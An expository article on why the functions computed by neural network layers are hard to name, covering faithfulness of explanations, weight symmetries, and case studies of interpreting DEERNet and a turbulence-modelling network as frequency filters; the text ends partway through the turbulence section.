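# Why the functions learned by a deep network's layers are hard to name, and what this means for faithful explanations

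## What a layer computes, and what it would take to name it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which becomes the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs match a collection of examples well enough. Engineers do not usually decide in advance what a particular layer will do.

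After training, a layer's weights are fixed, and so is its mapping from input numbers to output numbers, called the layer function. People who need to know why a network gave a certain answer usually want a named operation, not just the mapping. A named operation is a description of all or part of the layer function that a competent person already understands, such as "low-pass filter" or "logical AND". For many layers nobody has such a description, and when somebody offers one, it can be hard to tell whether it is right. This limits how far anyone can check an explanation of the network against what the network does.

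A network with N layers is a composition, f = f_N ∘ … ∘ f_1, which applies f_1 to the input, f_2 to the result, and so on up to f_N. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe networks as compositions of simple transformations. They point out that researchers can record every weight and every activation (the number one unit outputs for a given input), and argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Their subject is how networks learn, but much the same holds for a trained network. Each f_i is simple to write down, but how to interpret many such functions stacked together in human terms is a difficult open question, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020).

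### A layer function that is easy to name

Many image networks use convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights, called the kernel, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each number under the kernel by the matching weight and adds the products. For example, the kernel might be (−1, 0, 1), applied to a row of six brightness values, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, which is dark on the left and light on the right.

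| Pixels under the kernel | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | −2 + 0 + 2 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 8 | −2 + 0 + 8 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 8 | −2 + 0 + 8 | 6 |
| 8, 8, 8 | −8 + 0 + 8 | 0 |

The output is 0, 6, 6, 0. It is zero where the row is flat and positive where the brightness changes, because the kernel subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. "Edge detector" is a fair name for this kernel. Engineers have designed such kernels by hand, including the Prewitt and Sobel filters. *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel, 2020) explains that a convolutional network performs the same calculation with weights learned in training.

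After the weighted sum, a layer usually applies a nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without some nonlinear step, depth would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. In the example, ReLU leaves 0, 6, 6, 0 unchanged. If the row is reversed to 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2, the kernel gives 0, −6, −6, 0, and ReLU turns this into four zeros. So even in this very small case, an accurate name has to specify that the kernel and ReLU together detect edges from dark to light, reading left to right, and miss edges from light to dark.

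### Why later layers resist the same treatment

Cian and his co-authors trained a network with five convolutional layers to recognise 85 types of LEGO brick in photographs, then examined its kernels. In the first layer they found thin line detectors, some half-formed edge detectors, and many kernels of a more or less uniform colour. In the second layer they found nothing they could easily read. The network performed poorly. Its accuracy over all the yes-or-no labels was 84.71%, and since no photograph showed more than ten bricks, answering "absent" every time would have scored at least 88%. Its kernels are therefore weak evidence about well-trained networks. However, Cian and his co-authors explain the contrast between the layers in a way that does not depend on the network's quality. They say that kernels in a deeper layer develop to work with the outputs of the particular kernels before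 them.

A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), so a 3×3 kernel in the first layer has 27 weights, each of which multiplies the strength of a known colour at a known place. A later layer may receive 256 channels, each produced by an earlier kernel. Each output channel then uses 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 weights, and a layer with 256 output channels has 589,824. Suppose the weight for the top left corner of channel 117 is 0.4. The layer adds 0.4 times the value of channel 117 one place up and to the left, but if channel 117 has no name, a person can't interpret that weight. Some units are also polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. If channel 117 is one of them, no single name would fit it.

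Looking at activations instead of weights helps a little. In the last convolutional layer of the LEGO network, most channels responded almost only to bricks, and a minority responded to the background. This shows where in the picture a channel is active, but not which operation made it active there.

### The framework of Rizzo and colleagues

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, treat a model as a chain of N transformation steps, s_1 to s_N. In a neural network, each step is a layer. Each step s_i could learn any of n_i functions, which they call transformation functions. The number n_i is finite because computers store weights to limited precision; with real-valued weights it would be infinite. Training picks one function for each step, and the model is the composition of these functions.

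They give two reasons the result is opaque: the sets are very large, and a single function can map different intermediate features to the same outcome. Their example is a network that tells zebras from salmon, which it could do by anatomy (stripes or gills) or by habitat (savannas or rivers). They write that it is generally difficult to understand which kind of transformation a layer in a convolutional network represents, if it represents any that a human can understand.

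Rizzo and colleagues' most useful proposal is to divide an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is objective information extracted from the model, such as its weights. An interpretation is a hypothesis about what the evidence means, and applying it to the evidence gives the explanation. Attention layers show why the division matters. In a network that processes text, an attention layer forms a weighted average of the encoded words. The weights in this average are evidence. Many researchers interpreted a larger weight to mean that the word mattered more to the output. According to Rizzo and colleagues, later work disproved this interpretation, though the weights themselves were correct.

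They then suggest a score for the faithfulness of a whole explanation:

Φ = Σ ε_i φ_i

Here ε_i is the explanatory potential of the evidence at step i, roughly the share of the model the evidence bears on, and φ_i is the faithfulness of the interpretation of that step. If an explanation covers two layers, with potentials of 0.2 and 0.1 and faithfulness of 0.9 and 0.5, then Φ = (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.23.

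The 0.9 is hard to obtain because measuring φ_i directly means comparing the interpretation of the layer with a correct description of the layer function in human terms, and anyone who had that description would not need the score. Rizzo and his co-authors acknowledge that the faithful interpretation of attention is not known and that researchers can only propose candidates. They add that the literature contains no formal proofs of faithfulness, only a number of tests. They regard φ_i as beyond doubt only for simple models such as linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. The usual interpretation of the weights restates that sum.

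Tests of faithfulness do not fill this gap, because they can measure something other than what a layer computes. Grad-CAM, for example, colours the regions of a picture that count in favour of a label. The Grad-CAM paper reports a test that covered parts of the picture, recorded how the output changed, and took a high correlation with the colouring as a sign of faithfulness. This is a sensible check on how the output depends on the input, but it does not test the function of any single layer.

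The formula, which the paper offers only as an example, also has smaller problems. For attention, ε is a share of the model's parameters. For SHAP, which assigns an importance to each input feature by querying the model on many variants of an input, ε is the share of possible variants queried. Scores for the two methods are therefore not comparable, and if there are infinitely many possible variants, as the paper allows, ε is zero however good the interpretation is. The addition is also doubtful, because it can give the same score to very different failures in a chain where each layer works on the output of the one before. If ε is 0.5 for each of two layers, an account that is perfect for one layer and wholly wrong for the other scores 0.5, and so does an account that is half right about both.

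### Three questions about the same layer

Rizzo and his co-authors ask how anyone can tell which of the possible mappings led from one set of features to the next. That wording covers three questions, and they have different answers:

1. What function does the layer compute?
2. Many functions would have fitted the training data. Which of them did training select?
3. Given the function, which description of it is right?

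The weights determine exactly what the layer computes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist being able to measure and move every atom at will. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow.) They borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation but lack names for the algorithm and its goal.

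The zebra and salmon examples concern which function training selected. A network that relies on stripes and a network that relies on savanna grass compute different functions, but if every zebra in the data stands in a savanna, they can both score perfectly. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different learned functions are compatible with the training data and the test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.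 On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

Even on the ordinary images, two of the 50 networks picked at random gave different labels to 16% of the pictures on average. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, they differed on 51%. D'Amour and colleagues didn't need to name what any layer computes to establish this, because comparing outputs is enough to show that two functions differ. Finding out which cue a given network relies on takes more work, and networks do sometimes rely on the wrong one, as some chest X-ray classifiers have.

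Even when a trained network relies on the zebra and not on the grass, researchers can disagree about what one of its channels computes. One might call a channel in the fourth layer a stripe detector, while another calls it a detector of strong contrast at a certain scale. Both are describing the same numbers, so training does not explain their disagreement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics and call explanations identifiable if exactly one meets fixed standards of validity. They call them non-identifiable if the standards accept two incompatible explanations.

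People can explain the same thing for different purposes or at different levels of detail without contradicting one another, and Camburu shows that even trivial models often have more than one correct explanation in terms of input features. Méloux and his co-authors therefore count two explanations as incompatible only if they share the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They found many incompatible explanations for very small networks that compute simple logical functions.

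Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, given in terms of its own learned internal structure. This may be true even if several explanations pass the available tests. But anyone judging a particular explanation has to rely on those tests, and the evidence from Méloux and colleagues suggests that passing them is not enough to single out one explanation.

### Different weights, same function

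The weights fix the function, but reading meaning into individual weights is unreliable because different weights can give exactly the same function. For example, a network might have one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its input weight and applies ReLU. The network then multiplies each result by that unit's output weight and adds the two products.

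| Version | Input weights | Output weights | Hidden activations at x = 5 | Output at x = 5 | Output at x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 4 | 10, 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Units in the other order | −1, 2 | 4, 3 | 0, 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Input weight 2 doubled, its output weight halved | 4, −1 | 1.5, 4 | 20, 0 | 30 | 20 |

The outputs agree for every x, not only for the two values in the table. Reordering does not change the outputs because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Doubling and halving cancel because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a unit's input weights and bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) by α and dividing its output weights by α leaves the function unchanged.

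Reordering units leaves the network's output unchanged with any activation function, but rescaling their weights does so only with some, such as ReLU. If the unit with weights 2 and 3 used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, instead of ReLU, it would contribute 3 × tanh(1), about 2.28, to the output at x = 0.5. With the weights rescaled to 4 and 1.5, it would contribute 1.5 × tanh(2), about 1.45.

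For a fully connected ReLU layer with d hidden units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! reorderings and d independent scale factors. Ten units allow 3,628,800 orders, and each scale factor can take any positive value. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) says it is unknown when reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, but proves that for some architectures a substantial part of the possible weight settings has no others.

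*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the practical point that a quantity that changes under such a symmetry is a property of the chosen weights, not of the learned function. "This unit matters because its input weight is large" is therefore a poor explanation of the function, because the weight can be 2 or 4 without changing any output. An explanation can instead use the product of the unit's input and output weights, which is 6 in every row of the table, or the description "active when x is positive", since neither changes under the symmetry. The symmetries rule out certain careless explanations, but they do not cause the disagreement over the stripe detector, which would remain after any reordering or rescaling of the channels.

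### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard definitions in two papers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. "Reasoning process" is a loose phrase for what a function does, and they made the definition more precise in a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). There, they call an interpretation method faithful if it accurately describes causal information about how the model reached its decision.

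An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful, such as one shown to a judge who is using a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

Measuring whether explanations make users more successful doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would misdescribe what the model had done.

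"Accurately describes" can still mean several things, which small examples help distinguish. One network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Another computes 2 ReLU(x) − x, using a direct connection from input to output. Both return the absolute value of x. For x = −5, both compute 0 + 5; for x = 5, the first computes 5 + 0 and the second computes 10 − 5. The explanation "it splits the input into a positive and a negative part and adds their sizes" matches the output of both networks but is false of the second. Part of the literature nevertheless relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without defending it.

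Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate values that follow from the explanation must also closely match the model's activations at each layer, over some distribution of inputs. They describe explanatory faithfulness as matching the model's internal mechanisms, but their formal definition is weaker than that. Suppose two hidden units have the same value as each other on every input in the data, and on one input that value is 7. The output copies the first unit and gives the second a weight of zero. An explanation that names the second unit as the source still gets every activation right. Only an intervention exposes the error. If the second unit is set to 0 on that input, the output is still 7, but the explanation predicts 0. To match the mechanism, an explanation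 must correctly identify which values produce which, including under changes that never occur in the data.

By any of these standards, a printout of all the weights is faithful. Cian and his co-authors point out that pictures of kernels show every weight of a convolutional layer without loss, but a person can draw only basic conclusions from them. Faithful explanations can also fail in less obvious ways. Some text classifiers consist of a selector, which highlights part of the text, and a predictor, which receives only the highlighted words. The highlight is faithful because the predictor had no other input. But the selector can choose the label itself and encode it in the position of the highlight, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one label and the end for another. To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess the decision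 from the positions of the highlights alone. For one system on a set of film reviews, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They note that this does not prove that the predictor used the positions, only that nothing guarantees that it did not.

Naming the parts of a network in advance does not guarantee that the names describe what the parts compute. Neural module networks are built from modules, each named for its intended operation. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the modules' intermediate outputs and found that they differed from what the names suggested. Extra supervision of the modules during training and different module designs brought their behaviour much closer to their names, with little loss of accuracy.

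Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that we shouldn't expect strict faithfulness from an explanation people can use, because any such explanation leaves something out. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, which may vary across models, tasks and regions of the input space. For example, training seldom produces the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) exactly. Suppose it produces (−0.9, 0.1, 1.0). On the row 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 this kernel gives 0.4, 6.4, 7.0, 1.6, and most people would still call it an edge detector. But its weights add up to 0.2, so on a flat stretch it outputs a fifth of the brightness. On a uniform patch of brightness 40 it gives 8, which is more than the 7.0 it gave at the edge.

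## A two-layer signal-processing network whose layers were named

The name "edge detector" fits that last kernel only approximately. Chemists at the University of Southampton found names for both layers of DEERNet, a small network that estimates distances inside molecules from a magnetic signal, and those names are also approximate. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) call the simplest version of the network "completely interpreted" in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*. They had an unusual advantage because physicists already understood the problem the network solves.

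### Recovering distances from an oscillating signal

DEER stands for double electron–electron resonance. Biologists attach two magnetic tags, each carrying an unpaired electron, to a molecule such as a protein and record for a few microseconds how the electrons influence each other. According to *Strategies to identify and suppress crosstalk signals in double electron–electron resonance (DEER)*, the method generally measures distances from 1.5 nanometres up to 6–8 nanometres. The signal oscillates at a frequency proportional to 1/r³, where r is the distance between the tags, so halving the distance makes the signal oscillate eight times as fast.

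A sample contains many copies of the molecule in slightly different shapes. The instrument therefore records a sum over distances:

Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr

Here γ(r, t) is the signal from one pair of tags at distance r, and p(r) describes how common each distance is. We know γ from physics, so the signal is easy to compute from the distances. Biologists need to compute the distances from the signal, but this problem is ill-posed, which means that a tiny change in the signal can cause a large change in the estimated distances.

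A made-up case with two distances shows why. Suppose molecules at the two distances contribute amounts a and b, and the instrument takes two readings, a + b and a + 1.01b. Readings of 1 and 1.005 give a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Readings of 1 and 1.010 give a = 0 and b = 1. An error of half a percent in the second reading therefore changes the result from an even split between the distances to all the molecules being at the second distance. Real signals contain noise at least this large, as well as a slowly decaying background from neighbouring molecules.

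The usual remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, which finds a p(r) that fits the signal and is also smooth, meaning that its second derivative is small. Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*, point out that this broadens narrow peaks and splits broad ones. They trained neural networks instead, using simulated signals because the true distances in real samples are rarely known. The simulated samples had at most three peaks in p(r), yet the networks returned four peaks when given a signal from four distances. This suggests that they had learned something more general than how to fit up to three peaks.

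### Rotating the hidden units into a readable form

The simplest DEERNet computes

y = logsig(W₂ tanh(W₁x))

The input x is a list of 256 signal values ordered by time, and the output y is a list of 256 values of p(r) ordered by distance. W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. The function logsig maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the output from going negative.

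The hidden units between the two matrices have no such order. Their starting weights are random, and reordering the units leaves the output unchanged, so nothing in training encourages neighbouring units to do related things. A picture of W₁ has time along one side and the hidden units in arbitrary order along the other, and it looks like noise. Amey and colleagues call such a matrix scrambled.

Their method, descrambling, starts by inserting a matrix P and its inverse between W₁ and tanh:

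y = logsig(W₂ tanh(P⁻¹PW₁x))

Since P⁻¹P is the identity, the output stays the same, but PW₁x gives the hidden signal in different coordinates. P could simply reorder the units, but Amey and colleagues allow any rotation, so a new coordinate can mix all the hidden units. Rotations lose no information, and restricting P to them rules out the useless choice P = 0, which would make every signal flat.

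Choosing among the rotations requires some idea of what a readable signal looks like. Signals in time are usually smooth, so Amey and colleagues pick the P that minimises

‖D P f_k(X)‖²

Here f_k(X) is the array of values that the weighted sums in layer k produce for the whole training set X, and D takes the second derivative. In its simplest form, D adds the two neighbours of each value and subtracts twice the value. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 4 gives −3 and 3, and their squares add up to 18. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 0 and 0, so it has the better score. P must be the same for every signal in the training set. An optimiser starts with P as the identity, which changes nothing, and adjusts it until the score stops falling.

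The product PW₁ can then be read as a matrix whose hidden dimension is ordered. However, it can't be used as a layer in the network, because tanh acts on the original units. For example, if two hidden values are 1 and 1, tanh turns each into 0.76. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, and applying tanh and rotating back gives 0.63 and 0.63. The names that follow therefore describe the weighted sums in each layer, and Amey and colleagues assign no operation to the tanh between them.

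### The operations found in each layer

After descrambling, W₁ showed a pattern of interlocking waves. Amey and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, to both sides of the matrix. Each entry of the result is the amount of one input frequency that goes into one hidden frequency. An ordinary filter would have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, because it strengthens or weakens frequencies without shifting them.

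Amey and colleagues found three operations in this one matrix. A low-pass filter blocks high frequencies, where much of the noise lies. A notch filter blocks frequency zero, which removes the part of the signal that does not oscillate, mostly background. Within the band that gets through, the entries follow a cubic curve instead of the diagonal, and they interpret this as a cube-root rescaling of frequency. This rescaling makes physical sense because distances of 2, 3 and 4 nanometres produce frequencies in the proportions 1/8, 1/27 and 1/64, and the cube roots of these, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, are much more evenly spaced.

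For layer two, the researchers inserted a rotation after the tanh and chose it to make both the activations and the hidden side of W₂ smooth. The descrambled matrix turns fast oscillations into short distances and slow oscillations into long ones, as the task requires. They then used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output patterns. The matrix turns each input pattern into its paired output pattern, scaled by a fixed amount. The input patterns were slightly distorted sine waves, and the output patterns resembled Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, x, 2x² − 1, 4x³ − 3x. Each polynomial after x has one more turn than the one before it.

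The layer uses only the lower members of this family, so it cannot produce a very jagged p(r). Amey and colleagues think this is how DEERNet handles an ill-posed problem, by limiting the answer to smooth shapes much as Tikhonov regularisation does. They say it is unclear why the network learned Chebyshev polynomials in particular.

### Rebuilding the network from standard parts

To check these names, Amey and colleagues built a replica without a neural network. They replaced layer one with two textbook digital filters. A high-pass filter of order 256, with band edges at 0.001 and 0.008 in normalised frequency, acts as the notch at zero, and a low-pass filter of order 32 has band edges at 0.01 and 0.3. A single matrix T then rescales the frequencies and converts time to distance. On a simulated signal with a known answer, the filtered signal matched the correct one apart from noise, and the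 distances agreed reasonably well. Across a large set of signals, the filter bands needed occasional adjustment to match the network's performance. Amey and colleagues say that each adjustment had a physical explanation, but DEERNet handled the same signals with fixed weights.

The replica is good evidence that the named operations can solve the task, but much weaker evidence that DEERNet solves it this way. Similar outputs can come from different computations, as with the two networks for absolute value, and T does not come from DEERNet's weights. Amey and colleagues computed T by regularised least squares from simulated pairs of clean signals and distance distributions. T would have been the same if nobody had ever trained the network, so it cannot confirm the cube-root rescaling or the polynomials. The replica is also linear throughout, while DEERNet has two nonlinear steps.

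A substitute can perform very well without being a copy of the network. AIhub's *distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations* (2021) describes a method that extracts information from a trained network and uses it to adapt a wavelet transform, which breaks a signal into short localised waves. The adapted transform improved on the best previous predictions and is far more concise than a deep network.

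Replacing one layer at a time would be a stricter test. An engineer could write the proposed filter as a matrix H in the descrambled coordinates, rotate it back to P⁻¹H, replace W₁ with the result, and leave the trained W₂ unchanged. If the description of layer one omits something that W₂ depends on, the error should rise. The replica can't reveal such an omission, because T performs all the remaining computation regardless of what W₂ does.

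"Removes noise and background" is probably a loose description of what W₁ does, and there is some reason to think it omits something, since a single layer trained to do that job did it badly. Worswick and colleagues also trained networks in which the first part had to output the signal with noise and background removed and the second part had to find the distances. With one layer for each job, the cleaned signal was off by 35.5%, and the mean error in the distances was 27.6%, compared with 9.0% for an ordinary two-layer network. Training towards two targets is a different problem from training towards one, so this doesn't refute the reading of DEERNet.

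The other check is to compare networks trained separately. DEERNet uses 100 networks, trained from different random starting weights, to estimate its uncertainty. Amey and colleagues report the same interpretation for all of them, apart from details such as overall signs, phases and circular shifts. These networks seem to be alike even in their internal operations, whereas the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different seeds disagreed far more in their behaviour. This is evidence that training reliably produces one kind of solution for this task, but it is not independent evidence that the description is right, because a method that gives a wrong interpretation of one of these networks would probably give the same wrong interpretation of the other 99.

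### What the smoothness criterion contributes by itself

If descrambling tends to produce smooth waves, then finding smooth waves says little about the network. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, worked out exactly which rotations minimise the smoothness score. The answer has a simple form:

P = TUᵀ

(This T is not the replica's matrix.) The columns of U are the directions in which the hidden values vary most, strongest first. The columns of T are waves, smoothest first, and depend only on D. So the method draws the strongest direction in the hidden layer as the smoothest wave, the next strongest as the next smoothest, and so on.

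The best P is not unique. Each direction in U can have either sign, and a sine and a cosine of the same frequency are equally smooth, so any phase works equally well. Because P is supposed to yield the explanation, a layer may have several explanations, as Sule and colleagues note. Most of this freedom seems harmless, since signs and phases are among the details that Amey and colleagues saw vary across their 100 networks.

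A more serious problem appears when the layer's input has no structure, meaning that it varies equally and independently in every direction. Sule and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the descrambled layer then computes

Σ Tₙ σₙ ⟨vₙ, x⟩

The layer measures how strongly the input x contains a pattern vₙ, multiplies the result by σₙ, and outputs the wave Tₙ with that amplitude. Training determines vₙ and σₙ. The waves come from the smoothness criterion alone and would be the same in a layer with random weights. Real DEER signals have structure, but Sule and colleagues show that very noisy signals lead to nearly the same result.

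They then descrambled the first layer of a DEERNet in four ways. Three used an optimiser with different starting points or a different formulation. The fourth computed TUᵀ directly with an eigendecomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions in U without a search. The four rotations looked quite different, but the descrambled weights looked nearly the same, and all had the notch at zero.

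| Method | Share of the weights' norm outside the lowest band of hidden frequencies |
|---|---|
| No descrambling | 78.6% |
| Optimiser, starting from the identity | 5.9% |
| Optimiser, starting from T | 5.4% |
| Optimiser, different formulation | 7.6% |
| Eigendecomposition | 1.0% |

Sule and colleagues prefer the eigendecomposition because it gives the sharpest cut-off. But the formula P = TUᵀ suggests that this cut-off may not be evidence of filtering. The method assigns a matrix's few strong directions to the slowest waves, so any matrix with only a few such directions should show a narrow band of hidden frequencies, whether or not it filters anything.

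### Which names survive

Only some of the names depend on P. A rotation of the hidden units preserves length, so if an input frequency produces 3 in one hidden unit and 4 in another, its total strength is √(3² + 4²) = 5 before and after any rotation. The raw weights therefore determine how strongly layer one passes each input frequency. The names "low-pass filter" and "notch filter", understood as claims about which input frequencies get through, can be checked without descrambling.

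The cube-root rescaling is less secure, because it describes hidden frequencies, and the hidden units have frequencies only after someone has chosen P. But Sule and colleagues found related evidence in the input patterns vₙ of W₁, which no rotation of the hidden units can alter. They compared these with the corresponding patterns of the physical formula γ. Both showed cubic streaks in the Fourier picture, though the network's were noisier. They regard this as support for the filter interpretation. The comparison is by eye, and the argument behind it relies on assuming a network without tanh, but it suggests that training fitted W₁ to the physics of the signal.

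In layer two, the polynomials are on the distance side of W₂, whose order is already fixed. Replacing W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ leaves these output patterns unchanged, so Amey and colleagues' statement that singular value decomposition is informative only after descrambling applies only to the hidden side. Sule and colleagues found similar patterns with an eigendecomposition of the layer's outputs. The patterns alternate between odd and even functions, as polynomials of this kind do, but when compared with the Chebyshev polynomials one by one, each seemed to be a blend of several neighbouring members of the family. The patterns can safely be called "a set of smooth orthogonal polynomials". "Chebyshev" is a good approximation, but other families, such as the Legendre polynomials, also alternate between odd and even.

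The sine waves that Amey and colleagues found on the hidden side of W₂ are the weakest part of the account. They inferred from these waves that the network had learned frequency-division multiplexing, which sends several signals at once on separate frequencies. But the smoothness criterion pushes that side of the matrix towards sine waves whatever the weights are, so the waves may come from the method.

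### Three layers and beyond

Several features of DEERNet made its layers easier to name. Its two matrices contain at most 131,072 weights, very few by modern standards. The named operations are all linear, so matrix methods can find them. Amey and colleagues also knew from physics what to look for, and they admit to some discomfort at how much specialist knowledge they needed to recognise the operations, even after descrambling. For example, understanding the significance of a cubic curve requires knowing that the frequency depends on the cube of the distance.

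The most important advantage may have been that the input and output both have a natural order. In a two-layer network, this gives each weight matrix one ordered side. The input side of W₁ is ordered by time and the output side of W₂ by distance, and the best-supported names come from those sides. In a three-layer network, the middle matrix connects two sets of units that have no natural order.

The supplement to the preprint version, *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* (Amey, Keeley and colleagues, 2019), covers a three-layer network. Its outer layers resembled those of the two-layer version. The middle layer appeared to invert the phase of some frequencies but not others, which at first puzzled the researchers. They explain this using group theory. Length-preserving transformations form two separate sets, one of pure rotations and one that includes a reflection, with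 no continuous path between them. Training moves in small steps, so a network that started near the wrong set would be stuck there unless another layer supplied the inversion. The researchers tested this explanation by checking whether the determinant of the middle matrix was negative, and it was. This is weak support, since a matrix of random weights has a negative determinant half the time.

Amey and colleagues had more limited success with a network that removes noise from recordings of speech. Its input consists of 129 frequencies at each of eight moments, so they had no reason to expect smooth signals. Instead, they chose the rotation that concentrated the first weight matrix on its diagonal, where a frequency filter's weights would be expected to lie. Only about half of the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size, ended up on the diagonal. That half acts as a soft low-pass filter.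 The rest seems to average or cancel frequencies between the eight moments, but they left its exact role to specialists.

The DEERNet that chemists use has more layers than the two-layer network whose layers were named. Worswick and colleagues found that the mean error fell from 9.0% with two layers to 6.9% with five, and they built their ensemble of 100 from five-layer networks. Three of the five matrices in such a network have no ordered side. Amey and colleagues remark that interpreting a network removes the need for it, because engineers can apply the same filters directly. Chemists still use DEERNet, however. Russell, Cura and Lovett (2022) include it in *DEER Data Analysis Software*, their guide to six analysis packages, and a biology paper from October 2025, *A biased allosteric modulator functions as a molecular glue*, averages DEERNet's results with those of Tikhonov regularisation.

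Amey and colleagues say that larger networks might learn different strategies when trained from different starting weights, although they had not seen this happen. No one appears to have published a descrambling of a much larger network. Sule and colleagues returned to the two-layer DEERNet and warn that the method is unsuited to operations that are nonlinear or spread over several layers. They also prove that for a convolutional layer whose input has no structure, descrambling can only reorder the units.

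Some researchers working on similar problems now avoid having to recover the names by specifying part of what the network does before training. *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning* (2026) analyses a network for computed tomography in which three of the four layers are fixed operations and only one is learned, and compares it with a single learned matrix that does the whole reconstruction. In *Interpretable Operator Learning for Inverse Problems via Adaptive Spectral Filtering* (2026), a small network sets how much to damp each component of a solution. Its role as a filter is settled before training, so only the amount of damping remains to be learned and explained.

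## A turbulence network read as a set of frequency filters

Chemists found a low-pass filter in the first layer of DEERNet, and engineers at Rice University found low-pass and several other kinds of filters in a much larger network that helps simulate turbulent fluids. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023) say this is, to their knowledge, the first full interpretation of a convolutional network's kernels in turbulence or climate modelling, but that it is still difficult to understand what the whole network has learned.

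A turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes, and simulating them all takes a lot of computing. Engineers often use a coarse grid that misses the small eddies and add a correction for their effect on the large ones. The network estimates this correction, written Π, from two 128×128 maps of a two-dimensional flow. One shows the vorticity, or how fast the fluid spins at each point, and the other shows the stream function, from which engineers can calculate the velocity.

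The network has 11 convolutional layers, nine of them hidden, with ReLU after every layer except the last. Each hidden layer has 64 input and 64 output channels, with a separate 5×5 kernel for each input-output pair. That makes 64² = 4,096 kernels in each hidden layer and 36,864 in all nine. Every channel stays at 128×128, so a wave of a given length covers the same number of grid points throughout the network.

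### Reading a kernel as a filter

Applying a kernel to a pure wave gives a wave of the same frequency, possibly stronger, weaker or shifted. For example, the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 turns the wave cos(ωn), where n is the position along a row, into

[cos(ω(n − 1)) + 2 cos(ωn) + cos(ω(n + 1))]/4 = cos(ωn) × (1 + cos ω)/2

The factor (1 + cos ω)/2 is the kernel's frequency response. The same calculation for (−1, 2, −1)/4 gives (1 − cos ω)/2.

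| Input signal | Frequency ω | Response of (1, 2, 1)/4 | Response of (−1, 2, −1)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | π/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | π | 0 | 1 |

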